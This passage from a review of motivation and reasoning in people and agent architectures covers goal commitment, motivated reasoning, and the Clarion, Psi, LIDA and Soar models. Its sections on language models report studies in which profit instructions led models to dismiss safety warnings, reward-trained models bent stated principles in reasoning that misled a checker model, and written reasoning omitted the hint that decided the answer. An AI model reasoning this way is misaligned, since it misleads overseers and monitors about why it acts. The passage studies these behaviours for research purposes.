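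Bold agents did better when the world changed slowly, because cautious agents spent time rethinking plans that were still good. If the world changed fast and planning was quick, cautious agents did better because they noticed sooner when a hole disappeared or a better one appeared. Bold agents also improved if they replanned when their target disappeared. An agent can therefore keep to its plan most of the time and still respond to changes that matter.

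A simple calculation shows why both speeds matter. Suppose an agent checks its plan every *k* steps, each check takes as long as *c* steps, and the goal has a small chance *h* of vanishing at each step. On average, the agent walks about *k*/2 steps in vain before it finds out. The time it loses per step is then roughly

$$L(k)=\frac{c}{k}+\frac{hk}{2},\qquad k^{*}=\sqrt{\frac{2c}{h}}$$

where *k*\* is the interval that loses the least. If a check takes as long as one step and the goal has a 2% chance of vanishing at each step, the agent should check every 10 steps. If the chance rises to 8%, it should check every 5. And if a check takes only a hundredth of a step, it should check at every step even in the slower world. Committing to a plan for long stretches makes sense only for agents that find thinking slow or expensive.

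*Towards Self-Motivated, Cognitive, Continually Planning Agents* (Liu and Schubert, 2011) describes ME (Motivated Explorer), an agent in a small simulated world of places and roads. ME has no fixed goals. It looks several actions ahead, adds up the rewards it expects from each sequence, takes the first action of the best one and then plans again. Drinking, for example, is worth four times its current level of thirst, so it may go out of its way for a drink when it is thirsty and pass one by when it isn't.

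In one experiment, Liu and Schubert had ME pursue only one goal, consuming one particular thing. They raised the rewards it assigned to that goal and to whatever led towards it, and set most of its other rewards to zero. ME then ignored opportunities along the way and earned far less reward in total.

This shows the danger of a fixed goal, but it isn't quite a test of commitment, because the locked agent had stopped wanting most other things. A person with an intention still has her other desires but doesn't keep weighing them. ME's planning also seems to take no time in its world, which removes the main reason for having intentions. Kinny and Georgeff's results suggest that ME would have to plan less often if each round of planning delayed its next action.

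### Why people persist too long

People also hold on to goals longer than they should. In *Goal commitment is supported by vmPFC through selective attention* (Holton, Grohn and colleagues, 2024), 30 people played a game in which they filled fishing nets with crabs, fish or octopuses. On each trial they saw how many of each animal they could add. A net could hold only one kind, so anyone who switched lost what was already in it. Only full nets earned a reward. The offers drifted from trial to trial, and each had a 10% chance of a sudden jump.

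Suppose a player's net holds 100 animals and contains 60 crabs, and each trial offers 5 crabs or 25 fish. If the offers stay the same, filling the net with crabs will take eight more trials, but starting again with fish will take only four, so the player should switch. If the net contained 90 crabs, she would need only two more trials to finish and should carry on. So it can be right to stick with a nearly complete goal because little work remains, though the work already done makes no difference in itself.

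To find out when people should have switched, Holton and colleagues compared their choices with those of a model that simulated many possible futures and chose whichever animal would fill the net fastest on average. People's choices matched this model better than any simpler one, but people kept their goal longer than the model did. This bias grew as the net filled. It was also fairly stable, since those who persisted most in one session tended to do so in the next.

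The researchers think attention makes people reluctant to switch goals. Between decisions, they flashed pictures of the three animals and asked people where each had been. Performance on this memory test had no effect on the offers. People were faster and more accurate for the animal they were collecting, and their accuracy increased the longer they had been collecting it. People whose attention favoured the current goal more strongly also tended to be more reluctant to switch (a correlation of 0.50).

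A person might switch if the offer for her current animal fell sharply or the offer for another rose sharply. As the net filled, both changes affected people's decisions less than they should have according to the model, but people's sensitivity to good alternatives declined faster than their sensitivity to drops in the current offer.

This result supports O'Reilly's idea that the brain protects an engaged goal by making the alternatives matter less. But the protection grew gradually, and people could still switch when they had good reason to. Holton and colleagues argue that two entirely separate phases couldn't explain this flexibility. O'Reilly and colleagues' theory can accommodate the result if the boundary between the phases is gradual, since the theory allows a goal's activation to vary in degree.

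Brain scans linked the bias to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, low in the middle of the frontal lobes. Activity there tracked a person's progress even between decisions, and did so more strongly in people who persisted more. Holton and colleagues then gave the game to 23 patients with damage in various parts of the brain. Only damage to this region was associated with less persistence. The five patients with this damage filled each net about three-quarters of a trial faster than the other patients, and about as fast as healthy people of their age.

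Five patients is a very small sample, and the researchers decided to compare speeds only after seeing the results for persistence. Still, the scans and the patients' results implicate the same area, and the patients weren't just choosing at random. The area may not be specific to persistence, though. The review *Prefrontal modulation of striatal engagement* gives it a role in both selecting goals and sticking to them.

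People may persist too long because they use a method that usually works. *Building momentum* (Aenugu and O'Doherty, 2025) proposes that people judge a goal's future value from the momentum it has built up. In simulations, this simple method earns nearly as much reward as the best possible one, as long as the goal's prospects change gradually. It should do worst when prospects jump suddenly, as they did in Holton and colleagues' game. Holton and colleagues also point out that outside the laboratory, ignoring alternatives saves effort and avoids the losses that come with switching.

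Molinaro, August and colleagues also ran a version of the fishing game with language models. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3 were about as persistent as people, and GPT-5 was more so. Claude Sonnet 4.5 abandoned an animal in only 10 of its 40 runs, once in each. Centaur switched too readily and filled about 20 nets on average, compared with 39 for people. Gemini matched people's total, but Qwen3 filled only 34 nets despite its similar persistence, partly because it chose worse alternatives when it did switch. Gemini may have resembled people because it had trained on the original data, which were public.

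### When to stop

Rao and Georgeff described three levels of commitment in 1991. A blindly committed agent keeps an intention until it believes it has succeeded. A single-minded agent also drops the intention if it believes success is impossible. An open-minded agent also drops it if it no longer has the goal that the intention served. An agent in a changing world also needs a rule for switching to a better option, which none of these provides.

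| Reason to stop | What an agent does without this rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Success | Keeps working on a finished task | A robot brings coffee to someone who already has it |
| Impossibility | Keeps trying when nothing can work | A rat keeps pressing a disconnected lever |
| A better option | Passes up something it would value more | A player collects 5 crabs a trial when she could have 25 fish |
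| A lapsed reason | Achieves something that no longer serves any purpose | A runner books a hotel for a cancelled race |

Even success can be hard to recognise. O'Reilly and colleagues began their work partly because their computer model could not detect when it had reached a subgoal and move on to the next step. They concluded that a goal must include a clear end and a way to perceive progress. Some goals, such as the runner's goal of staying healthy, have no end, so she needs to know when she has done enough for today.

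An agent can rarely be certain that a goal is impossible, so it has to rely on signs. O'Reilly and colleagues suggest that a lasting lack of progress makes people first change their plan and only later give up the goal, which they find much more painful. But visible progress can mislead. Someone who gave up on a potion after eight failures would stop with only four of the 12 recipes left to try. Latent progress, here the number of recipes ruled out, is a better guide. By that measure, she should continue while there are untried recipes and suspect a mistake once she has tried them all. Simon's rule of stopping after trying every method has the same effect, though it works only if the list of methods is short.

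An agent should switch to an alternative only when it looks better than the current option by some margin. If the agent switches for every slight improvement, it will keep losing its progress, as Centaur did with its nets. The margin should cover the effort of switching and allow for errors in the agent's estimates. It should not grow just because the agent has already invested a lot in the current option.

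To notice that a reason has lapsed, the agent has to remember the reason. Luck and d'Inverno cite the philosopher Aaron Sloman, who observed that a mere subgoal sometimes comes to be valued as an end because the agent has lost the information about what it was for. The runner might start timing her practice runs to prepare for the marathon, and still be trying to beat her record years after she stopped racing. In Luck and d'Inverno's own design, a goal lasts until the agent explicitly destroys it, which it does when dropping the goal would serve its motivations better than keeping it. The greedy agent should therefore drop the robbery if it inherits a fortune. (Language-model agents can also lose track of a goal without deciding to drop it, which researchers call goal drift.)

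However, a motivation can weaken briefly while the reason for the goal remains. At six on a cold morning, the runner may not want to run a marathon at all. If she checked her goals against her motivations then, she would drop this one, and by lunchtime she would probably want it back. An agent with changeable motivations does better to check whether the facts behind its decision have changed than to ask how much it wants the goal right now. The runner, for example, could check whether the race is still on and whether she is fit to run it.

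## When motives bias reasoning

A runner who checks whether she is fit to race may get the answer wrong because she wants a particular answer. She may see an ache in her knee as a reason to pull out if she would rather stay in bed, but dismiss the same ache if she has already paid for the hotel.

A motive can also direct thought to a question without favouring an answer. Simon suggested that motives control attention. Someone who worries about her knee, for example, will think about it more, but she may still want the truth. In *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, Kunda (1990) calls a wish to be right, whatever the answer, an accuracy goal, and a wish to reach a particular conclusion a directional goal.

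Accuracy goals usually make people think more carefully. In a simulated murder trial, Philip Tetlock found that people were less influenced by the order of the evidence if they knew, before seeing it, that they would have to justify their judgement to others. Learning this afterwards had no such effect. But careful thought can also go wrong. In a later experiment, people who expected to justify their predictions about someone gave more weight to irrelevant details about that person.

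### Believing what one can justify

Kunda argues that people with a directional goal, meaning a wish to reach a particular conclusion, try to build a case for it that would persuade a neutral observer. They reach that conclusion only if they can find enough support for it. They feel objective because they don't notice that a different goal would have brought different memories to mind.

In experiments by Rasyid Sanitioso, Kunda and Geoffrey Fong, some students learned that extraverts do better academically and others that introverts do. Those in the second group recalled more occasions when they had been introverted, and recalled them faster. Both extraverts and introverts rated themselves as more extraverted when they thought extraversion was an advantage, but the extraverts still rated themselves well above the introverts, because what the students already knew about themselves limited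 how far their ratings could shift.

The students' views of themselves might have shifted even if no wish influenced them. Someone who already expects to succeed, and then learns that extraverts succeed, has some reason to think she is an extravert. Kunda acknowledges that in the 1970s critics reinterpreted all the evidence for motivated reasoning as this kind of ordinary inference from what people already believed.

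People can also examine unwelcome evidence more critically than welcome evidence. In an experiment Kunda published in 1987, people read an article claiming that caffeine was dangerous for women. Women who drank a lot of coffee were less convinced than women who drank little, but among men, who were not at risk, coffee drinking made no such difference. If heavy coffee drinkers were less convinced only because they knew more evidence in coffee's favour, the men should have shown the same pattern.

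Experimenters can also assign motives at random. *Modeling Motivated Reasoning in Law* (2025) cites studies in which people judged the same facts differently depending on their legal role. In some of these studies, Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and colleagues randomly assigned people to one side of a lawsuit and asked them to predict the judge's award. Their predictions favoured their own side, but much less if they read the case before learning which side they were on. Because the sides were assigned at random, differences in prior beliefs can't explain the bias, and the effect of timing suggests that it arises largely as people take in the evidence.

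### Four ways into a Bayesian reasoner

A Bayesian reasoner starts with a prior, a degree of belief held before seeing the evidence, and updates it by

$$\text{new odds}=\text{prior odds}\times\frac{\Pr(\text{evidence}\mid\text{true})}{\Pr(\text{evidence}\mid\text{false})}$$

Suppose the runner starts out 50% sure that her knee has healed. A practice run goes well two times in three if it has healed, and one time in three if it hasn't, so each good run doubles the odds and each bad run halves them. She has one good run and then two bad ones. The odds go from 1 to 2, then back to 1, then to ½, or a probability of 33%. Wanting the knee to have healed could raise her estimate above this in several ways.

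| Where the wish enters | What she does | Her belief that the knee has healed |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | Counts all three runs | 33% |
| The prior | Starts out 80% sure | 67% |
| The evidence sampled | Forgets one of the bad runs | 50% |
| The weight given to it | Blames both bad runs on her shoes | 67% |
| The moment of stopping | Stops after the first run | 67% |

In Kunda's account, biased memory search affects which evidence people sample, and uneven scrutiny affects how much weight they give it. She credits Arie Kruglanski and colleagues with the idea that motives also affect when people stop reasoning. They held that people with different goals reason in much the same way but "freeze" at different points.

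Stopping early can mislead the runner even if she remembers every run and weighs it fairly. Suppose the knee has not healed. If she always does three runs and goes by the majority, 26% of the time she wrongly concludes that it has healed. If she instead stops as soon as good runs outnumber bad ones, and otherwise continues to the third, she reaches the wrong conclusion 41% of the time. She has a 33% chance of a good first run, and a further 7% chance of a bad run followed by two good ones.

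Her degree of belief is still correct, though. When she stops, she is 67% sure her knee has healed, and if half of all runners in her position have healed knees, 67% of those who stop this way do. Errors arise when she concludes from 67% that it has healed, or tells her coach only that most of her runs went well. A coach who assumes she had planned three runs would put the chance that her knee has healed at 74%.

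### Does being good with numbers make bias worse?

People who reason well might be better at justifying the conclusions they want. Dan Kahan and colleagues tested this idea, known as motivated numeracy, by asking people to interpret a table of results that is easy to misread. *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data* gives an example with invented figures. Crime rose in 223 cities with gun control and fell in 75, while it rose in 107 cities without gun control and fell in 21. Crime therefore rose in a smaller share of the cities with gun control (75%) than of those without (84%), but gun control looks bad to a reader who compares only 223 with 107.

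In Kahan's experiment, people who were good with numbers read a table of data more accurately than others did when it was about a skin cream, or when the right answer suited their politics. When the right answer went against their politics, they did no better than anyone else, so the most numerate people were the most politically divided.

The result has not held up well. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023), in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, list one independent replication (in Australia), six failures and three mixed results. One of the failures, *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning*, found no significant difference between Democrats and Republicans among 1,114 people who read tables about masks, vaccines and similar topics. One of the mixed results is *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy*, by Persson and colleagues (2021).

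Kahan and a colleague had replied that some of these studies used small or unrepresentative samples. Stagnaro and colleagues therefore preregistered a test with 2,355 people from a representative American panel, about twice the original sample. One of the original authors had agreed beforehand that the panel was suitable. People were 9 percentage points more likely to read the table correctly when the answer suited their politics, but numeracy helped by almost exactly the same amount whether or not the answer suited them. On gun control, the topic Kahan had used, the political bias was 19 points in the less numerate half and 2 points in the more numerate half. That difference was not significant, but it was in the opposite direction from the one Kahan's theory predicts.

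The 9-point bias might not come from a motive either. Ben Tappin, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand argued in 2020 that experiments of this kind don't separate what people want to be true from what they already believe, because Democrats and Republicans differ in both. Someone who calculates that a friend is nine feet tall will check the sum again because the answer is implausible, even if she has no wish for her friend to be shorter. Likewise, a person with strong reasons to think that gun control works may sensibly recheck a table that seems to show the opposite. Numerate people might do this more, so prior beliefs could explain even Kahan's original pattern.

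Stagnaro and colleagues tried to separate the effect of politics from that of prior beliefs by also asking people what they already believed. Controlling for these beliefs reduced the effect of politics only from 9 points to 8, while a match with prior beliefs added a further 6 points. This supports some kind of motivated reasoning, but a survey question measures belief imperfectly, and the part it misses may still appear as an effect of politics. *Motivated reasoning about climate change* also found biased judgements but was inconclusive about whether numeracy affects the direction of the bias. There is thus fairly good evidence that people read data in favour of their own side, but it is doubtful that clever people do it more.

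### Plans that begin with a loss

A motive can also cut reasoning short when the reasoner has no preferred conclusion. A planner with two options at each of eight steps has 256 sequences to consider, so she has to ignore some. In *Bonsai Trees in Your Head*, Huys, Eshel and colleagues (2012) found that people tend to stop considering a sequence as soon as they reach a large loss.

Suppose one plan loses 70 points and then gains 140, while another gains 20 twice. The first is worth 70 and the second 40. Someone who stops evaluating the first plan at the loss, which is called pruning, doesn't consider the 140 and chooses the second plan. Loss aversion makes the loss count for more, but the person still considers what follows it. If they felt losses 20% more strongly, the first plan would still be worth 56 to them and they would choose it. Huys and colleagues found pruning that loss aversion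 did not explain.

People continued to prune even when it led to much worse results, so they weren't just saving effort where it made little difference. Huys and colleagues attribute this to the Pavlovian system, which *Models of morality* describes as producing automatic approach to good things and withdrawal from bad ones. This system usually acts on the body, as when a rat backs away from a lever that predicts a nasty taste, but here it seems to act on a line of thought. In terms of the Bayesian example, the planner stops sampling too early because an imagined loss is unpleasant, not because she hopes the plan is bad. She may even miss the plan she would most like to find.

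Pruning is still useful, because finding the best branches to cut is itself too much work, and a rule that drops plans with a terrible first step often saves time without making the final choice much worse. The rule fails where gains regularly follow losses, as in marathon training.

### Can rationalising be useful?

People also reason after they act. When they rationalise, they work out beliefs and desires that would have made an action sensible, although something else caused it. Cushman (2020), in *Rationalization is rational*, argues that this can be useful. Habits, instincts and social norms often contain good information, but not in a form that people can use to plan. A person can turn some of that information into explicit beliefs by treating an action as if it had been reasonable and asking what would have made it so. Cushman calls such transfers of information between systems "representational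 exchange".

For example, the runner may avoid a certain road because of several near misses she no longer remembers. Her habit records that the road is bad, but not why. If she tells herself that she avoids it because drivers there go too fast, she has made up her reason, but it may well be true. She can now use it to plan, and avoid other fast roads too.

Inferring a preference from an action works only if the action was a good guide. A rat that keeps pressing a lever for spoiled food is following a habit that was once useful. If it could rationalise, it might conclude that it still likes the food, and its planning system would then repeat the habit's mistake.

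Several replies question the supposed benefit of rationalisation. Thomas and Sarnecka point out that rationalising sometimes improves decisions by making beliefs less accurate. A runner who has trained hard may come to overrate the pleasure of running, and so keep going. Altay and Mercier (2020) think rationalisation exists mainly to protect people's reputations, and affects their later behaviour because others hold them to what they have said. In *Evidence for the rationalisation phenomenon is exaggerated*, Stafford disputes how well established the phenomenon is.

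Altay and Mercier's account could in principle be tested against Cushman's. If people rationalise mainly to extract information from their actions, as Cushman proposes, they should do it about as much in private as in public, and more after actions that come from reliable habits. If they do it to manage their reputation, as Altay and Mercier propose, they should do it most when someone might ask them to explain themselves. People also make up excuses before they act, which fits Cushman's account less well because there is no action yet to learn from.

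### Language models with a side to take

Language models write out reasons for their answers, so researchers can look for the same biases in them. Some researchers give a model a persona, such as a Republican of a certain age and income. Saloni Dash and colleagues reported in 2025 that models with personas showed human-like motivated reasoning. Pate, He and colleagues (2026), in *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs*, mostly left the personas out. They gave ten models the materials from four studies of political reasoning, including instructions that had pushed people towards their party's position. No model's answers correlated strongly with people's across conditions, and only three models answered often enough to be compared on all four studies.

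This result is not very surprising, because a model with no party affiliation has no side to favour. But when Pate and colleagues gave some models demographic details for one of the studies, those models still didn't reproduce the human pattern.

Wali and Tayyab (2026), in *Before You Poll with LLMs*, examined how LLM personas change their minds. They based 526 personas on real American voters who had read balanced briefings and discussed them in 2019. The voters' hostility towards the other party fell by 0.21 points on a scale from 0 to 10. Given the same briefings, GPT-5.1's personas became 0.50 points more hostile. Personas from three other models became 1.0 to 1.4 points less hostile, and those from a fifth model barely changed.

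Wali and Tayyab suggest that the models fall back on a stereotype of the persona instead of reasoning from the briefing. They accept that they can't distinguish this from associations learned in training by looking at behaviour alone. In their control condition, where the briefings were about pasta, gardening or chess, the personas of both GPT-5.1 and Gemini still became 0.75 points less hostile, so some of the change has nothing to do with the arguments. The comparison with people is also uneven, because the voters had talked to one another.

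Instructions can also bias a model's reasoning. In *The Profit Alignment Problem*, Eric So (2026) had eight models assess ambiguous warnings at a fictional company. In one case, safety incidents had gone from one to two to four over three quarters, and the company's safety coordinator said they were still below the reporting threshold. Telling the models to maximise profit made them 6.8 percentage points more likely to accept such reassurances, and recommendations to inform the board fell from 74% to 61%. Nearly every model's reasoning mentioned the risk with or without the profit goal, but models given the goal more often used profit as a reason to dismiss the risk. The goal hardly affected three of the models.

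In a follow-up with four models, telling them to put safety first barely changed their judgements. The paper takes this as evidence that the direction of the goal is what matters. But asking for "reasonable diligence", or for profit together with safety, shifted judgements nearly as much as asking for profit alone, although those two results narrowly missed statistical significance. Perhaps any business-like instruction makes a model less inclined to raise an alarm.

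The models may also have been doing as they were told, since a company that asks for profit may want fewer alarms. Their lower ratings of the risk's severity are harder to excuse, because a goal doesn't change the facts. But the ratings a model reported may not reflect how it had judged the risk.

### Reasoning that follows the reward

Howe and Carroll (2025), in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, used reinforcement learning to bias a small model, Llama 3 8B Instruct. They rewarded one copy for recommending a smaller payoff now over a larger one later, and another copy for the reverse. They then gave each copy a set of principles that favored the opposite choice.

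As training went on, both copies ignored the principles more often and increasingly twisted them in their written reasoning to fit the rewarded choice. One copy that was supposed to value long-term benefit took the immediate payoff and justified it by writing "I may not even need it in a year". The same thing happened with safe and risky choices, and with harmful requests. A larger model rated how motivated the reasoning was on a five-point scale, and its rating was within one point of a researcher's on 46 of 50 examples.

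The justifications could also mislead others. Howe and Carroll asked an untrained copy of the small model to check whether answers followed the principles. In a growing number of cases, the copy caught a violation when it saw only the answer but missed it after also reading the reasoning. A more capable checker made this mistake in at most 2 of about 60 cases.

Howe and Carroll used only one small model and ran each experiment once. In their main prompt for most tasks, they also asked the model which answer it thought was right before it went through the principles, which encourages it to justify a choice it has already made. When they told it only to follow the principles, it did so more often, though its compliance still usually declined with training.

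In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) looked for signs that a model has settled on an answer before it starts to reason. They gave three small models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a statement that an expert favours answer A. They counted a model as motivated if it switched to the hinted answer, and studied cases where its reasoning didn't mention the hint. They used the model's internal activity before it wrote anything to predict whether it would switch. These predictions were about as accurate as those of another language model that had read all the reasoning.

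An expert's opinion is evidence, so switching is not a bias in itself. The problem is that the written reasons don't mention that opinion. The prediction also doesn't prove that the model had already decided, because its activity might show only that it was unsure of the answer, and an unsure model is easier to sway.

### Bias or imitation?

A language model learns from text in which people defend what they want to believe, so it can produce biased arguments just by imitating that text. Biased answers from a model given a persona are the weakest evidence that it is doing more than imitating, because a model playing an angry partisan may be predicting, rightly or wrongly, how such a person would answer.

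Howe and Carroll's experiment is better evidence because both copies had learned from the same text and differed only in their reward, yet they argued in opposite directions. Imitation may explain why the excuses sound human, but not why each copy excused a different choice. The instructions in So's study also changed the direction of the arguments, but imitation could explain that result, since a model could have learned from text how a profit-minded employee writes.

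This still leaves open whether the reasoning produces the answer or only accompanies it. In Kunda's account the justification matters, because people give up the conclusion they want if they can't support it. A trained model might instead make the rewarded choice out of something like habit and give reasons that don't affect it. An experimenter could test this by replacing the model's reasoning with a fair account of the principles and letting it continue to a choice. If the model then followed the principles, its own reasoning had been helping to keep it on the rewarded choice. If it chose as before, the reasons probably made little difference.

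## Agent architectures that join motivation and reasoning

Most of the theories covered so far explain one link between motive and thought, such as how hunger raises the value of food or how a wish affects what people remember. A cognitive architecture is a computer model of a whole mind. Its memory systems and its ways of learning and choosing stay the same from task to task, while the knowledge it holds changes. Its designers have to specify how the parts fit together, or the program won't run. The belief-desire-intention loop does this for plans and commitments but takes the agent's desires as given. Some architectures also try to explain where desires come from.

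### Clarion: from drives to goals

Clarion, which Ron Sun and his colleagues developed, has two kinds of knowledge in each of its parts. Neural networks hold implicit knowledge, which the agent can't inspect, and rules hold explicit knowledge, which it could in principle put into words. In *Motivational Representations within a Computational Cognitive Architecture* (2009), Sun likewise divides motivation into implicit drives and explicit goals. Many drives can be active at once, but the agent pursues one goal at a time.

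Clarion's drives include hunger and thirst, but also curiosity, fairness, achievement and "honor", which means obeying social norms. This stretches the usual sense of a drive. Wilson, Helie and Sun, in *The Motivational and Meta-Cognitive Subsystems*, count any internally felt need, whether or not behaviour can reduce it. They calculate a drive's strength as

$$ds_d=\text{gain}_d\times\text{stimulus}_d\times\text{deficit}_d+\text{baseline}_d$$

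The deficit is how much the agent lacks something or, for a social drive, how strongly it is disposed to care. The stimulus is how relevant the current situation is to the drive. The gain sets how much the drive counts, and the baseline is the drive's strength when nothing triggers it.

Because the formula multiplies stimulus by deficit, a cue's pull depends on the agent's need, as in Toates's theory. But with no baseline, a starving agent would never look for food it couldn't already see or smell. For hunger, Wilson, Helie and Sun therefore use a different version:

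$$ds_{\text{food}}=0.95\times\max(0.3\times\text{deficit},\ \text{stimulus}\times\text{deficit})$$

Suppose a simulated runner is halfway through a practice run, with a food deficit of 0.8 and no food nearby. Her food drive is 0.95 × 0.3 × 0.8, or about 0.23. Her achievement drive has a gain of 0.4 and a baseline of 0.1. If its stimulus and deficit are both 0.9, its strength is 0.4 × 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1, or about 0.42.

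Each drive then supports the goals that would serve it:

$$gs_g=\sum_d \text{relevance}_{d\to g}\times ds_d$$

If finishing the run serves only the achievement drive and buying food serves only the food drive, each with a relevance of 1, the two goals have strengths of 0.42 and 0.23. Clarion chooses between them at random, with a probability proportional to *e* raised to the goal's strength divided by a "temperature". At a temperature of 0.1, the runner has an 88% chance of carrying on. Then she passes a bakery, and the food stimulus rises to 0.9. She is no hungrier, but her food drive is now 0.68 and she has a 93% chance of stopping to eat. A designer can give the current goal a bonus to prevent an agent from flipping between goals. With a bonus of 0.2 for finishing the run, her chance of stopping falls to 65%.

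Clarion's metacognitive subsystem sets goals and also monitors and adjusts how the agent thinks. It can filter what the other parts receive, interrupt a line of reasoning or change how fast the agent learns. It also produces the reward the agent learns from, by evaluating how well a new situation satisfies the agent's goal and drives. Homeostatic reinforcement learning likewise derives reward from the agent's own needs.

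The subsystem also sets how likely the agent is to act on its explicit rules instead of its implicit networks. In the bakery, the runner may have a rule against eating pastries before a run and a network trained through experience that leads her to reach for them. Strong drives to avoid something bad, which Clarion treats as anxiety, make her more likely to act on the network.

### A simulation of anxiety and stereotypes

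*A Motivationally Based Computational Interpretation of Social Anxiety Induced Stereotype Bias* (Wilson, Sun and Mathews, 2010) applied this idea to an experiment that Lambert and colleagues published in 2003. On each trial, participants saw a face for a fifth of a second, then a gun or a tool for a tenth of a second, and had to identify the object quickly. The experimenters had told some participants that their answers would stay private and others that they would have to discuss their answers with the group.

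In a study by Lambert and colleagues, people mistook tools for guns more often after a Black face (24%) than after a white one (22%). Stereotyped errors of this kind were more common among people who expected a discussion than among those in the private group. The researchers used the errors to estimate two quantities. Control, the chance that someone responded to the object itself, was 0.60 in the private group and 0.53 in the group expecting a discussion. Bias, the chance of answering "gun" after a Black face when control failed, was 0.56 in both groups. Expecting a discussion therefore seems to have weakened people's control without strengthening the stereotype.

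Wilson and colleagues gave their simulated agents one drive, honor. Its strength is tanh(0.12*x*) in the private group and tanh(0.36*x*) in the public one, where *x* is the agent's disposition to anxiety, from 0 to 5, and tanh is a curve that rises from 0 and levels off at 1. The probability of using explicit rules is then

$$p=-0.38\,ds^2+0.2\,ds+0.58$$

| Disposition to anxiety | Group | Strength of the drive | Probability of using rules |
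|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Private | 0.24 | 0.61 |
| 2 | Public | 0.62 | 0.56 |
| 5 | Private | 0.54 | 0.58 |
| 5 | Public | 0.95 | 0.43 |

In this model, an anxious agent that cares a lot about social norms is more likely to break them. The results from 128 agents closely matched those from humans, with control at 0.60 in private and 0.52 in public.

However, Wilson and colleagues took important settings from the data they were trying to explain. They trained the network to pair Black faces with guns about 56% of the time because that was the human bias, and they chose two curves for the drive because the audience had reduced control in anxious people. Once control and bias are fixed, the error rates can be calculated without Clarion. The chance of mistaking a tool for a gun after a Black face is the chance that control fails multiplied by the bias. In private this is 0.40 × 0.56, or 22.4%,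 the same as in the simulation. In public it is 0.47 × 0.56, or 26.3%, compared with 27% in the simulation.

The drive does offer a reason why control fell. The curve also predicts that a little anxiety should improve control, but from 0.58 to 0.61 at most, which would be hard to detect. A better test would be to keep the curves as they are and predict how people behave in front of a different audience.

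A later Clarion paper, Gomez and Sun's *A "Rational" Framework for Self-Control* (2024), has similar problems. Gomez and Sun simulated an experiment in which people who had just ignored distracting words did slightly worse on memory tests. They propose that the effort partly satisfied the drive for achievement, which left less reason to think explicitly. They made the drive fall faster in the group that had ignored the words, so the simulated scores were bound to differ in the same direction as the human scores. They report that the human difference was not statistically significant. In their other simulation, people chose between fruit and chocolate while remembering either one digit or eight. Here Gomez and Sun set the level of explicit thinking by hand, so changes in drives did not explain the difference between the groups. They say they were not aiming for a quantitative fit.

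### Psi: needs that change the style of thought

Dietrich Dörner's Psi theory also starts with needs, each with a target level. The further a need is from its target, the stronger the urge it produces. Besides food, water and bodily safety, Psi agents need acceptance by others, certainty about what will happen, and competence, which is the ability to meet their needs. An agent that keeps failing therefore develops a need to succeed at something. Psi agents choose which need to pursue by weighing both the strength of each urge and the chance of satisfying it.

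Urges also change a few general settings that affect all of the agent's thinking. Arousal makes the agent more ready to act. Resolution determines how much detail it considers when it perceives, remembers and plans. A selection threshold determines how much stronger a competing motive must be to replace the current one. Suppose the agent is fetching water, a motive with a strength of 0.40, and finding food has a strength of 0.45. With a threshold of 0.1, the agent keeps fetching water. It would switch to food if the threshold fell below 0.05. The threshold resembles Clarion's bonus for the current goal, except that it rises when a need is urgent.

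Psi has no separate module for emotion. Anger, for example, is high arousal with low resolution and a high selection threshold, so an angry agent acts quickly, overlooks details and is hard to distract. In Ho and colleagues' account of planning, people leave out the details that matter least to their goal, whereas a Psi agent under pressure considers less detail in general and may miss something important.

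Joscha Bach turned Psi theory into a working architecture, MicroPsi, which has also controlled robots. But most of Psi's predictions are qualitative. Programmers often chose its numerical values just to make the agent work, and experiments rarely support them. Researchers have fitted its emotional settings to people with different personalities, but a single match is weaker evidence for a model that can imitate many personalities this way.

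### LIDA: feelings and attention

Franklin argues in *LIDA* that an agent in a complicated world needs a mechanism to pick out what is most salient, because it can't consider everything it perceives and remembers before it acts. His LIDA architecture does this about ten times a second. Pieces of the current situation form groups that compete for attention, and LIDA makes the winning group available to all its memories and to the process that selects an action.

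Feelings affect this competition. If an ache in the runner's knee, a passing car and a song in her head compete for her attention, the ache has an advantage because it is unpleasant. Once she notices it, it may remind her of an earlier injury, and she may slow down. Her motives therefore influence what she thinks about before she compares any options. McCall, Franklin and colleagues (2020) describe motivation in LIDA at several speeds, including alarms, which call for a quick response; appraisal; attraction and aversion; and slower planning.

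LIDA's emphasis on attention fits Simon's view of motivation, but it doesn't by itself explain wishful thinking. If only the strength of a feeling mattered, a painful memory would come to mind as easily as a pleasant one. To reproduce Kunda's results, LIDA would also have to favour memories that support the conclusion the agent wants.

IDA, the program LIDA grew out of, helped the US Navy assign sailors to new posts, and former staff who had done this job tested it. That is good evidence that the general design can do useful work, but it doesn't show how much the feelings contribute.

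### Soar: goals from gaps in knowledge

Soar, which dates from the early 1980s, began as a theory of problem solving. An agent in some state chooses an operator, which is a step that changes the state. If it doesn't know enough to choose or apply one, it reaches an impasse. According to *NL2GenSym* (2025), Soar then automatically creates a subgoal to resolve the impasse.

Suppose an office robot running Soar could deliver either a coffee or a parcel first and has no rule for choosing between them. Making that choice becomes its new goal, and it might imagine each delivery or recall a similar case. *Emotions are Recognized Patterns of Cognitive Operations in Closed Control Loops* (2025) explains that Soar then stores the solution as a new rule, a process called chunking. Next time, the robot can choose at once. The rule works somewhat like a habit, but it depends on the facts the robot reasoned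 from. If the robot chose the coffee because someone had asked for it, the rule need not apply when nobody has.

So Soar can explain why an agent wants to know which delivery to make first, but not why it wants to deliver anything, because a programmer supplies the original task. Simon's argument that limited capacity forces an agent to choose among its needs applies only partly to Soar. According to *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar* (2022), Soar selects only one operator at a time, but its working memory has no capacity limit.

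Researchers later added something like motivation to Soar. Marinier, Laird and Lewis (2008), in *A computational unification of cognitive behavior and emotion*, combined it with appraisal theory, which holds that emotions come from judging how events affect one's goals. An experimental version also used these appraisals as reward, but *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* (2025) notes that standard Soar has no such reward.

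### Active inference: preferences as expectations

Active inference, which Karl Friston and colleagues developed, tries to do without a separate quantity for reward. It describes an agent's preferences as observations the agent expects to make. For example, a person expects a body temperature of about 37 degrees, and puts on a coat in cold weather to keep that expectation true. Telic states also build preferences into an agent's description of the world, but active inference expresses the preferences themselves as probabilities.

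Instead of choosing the policy with the highest value, the agent favours the one with the lowest expected free energy:

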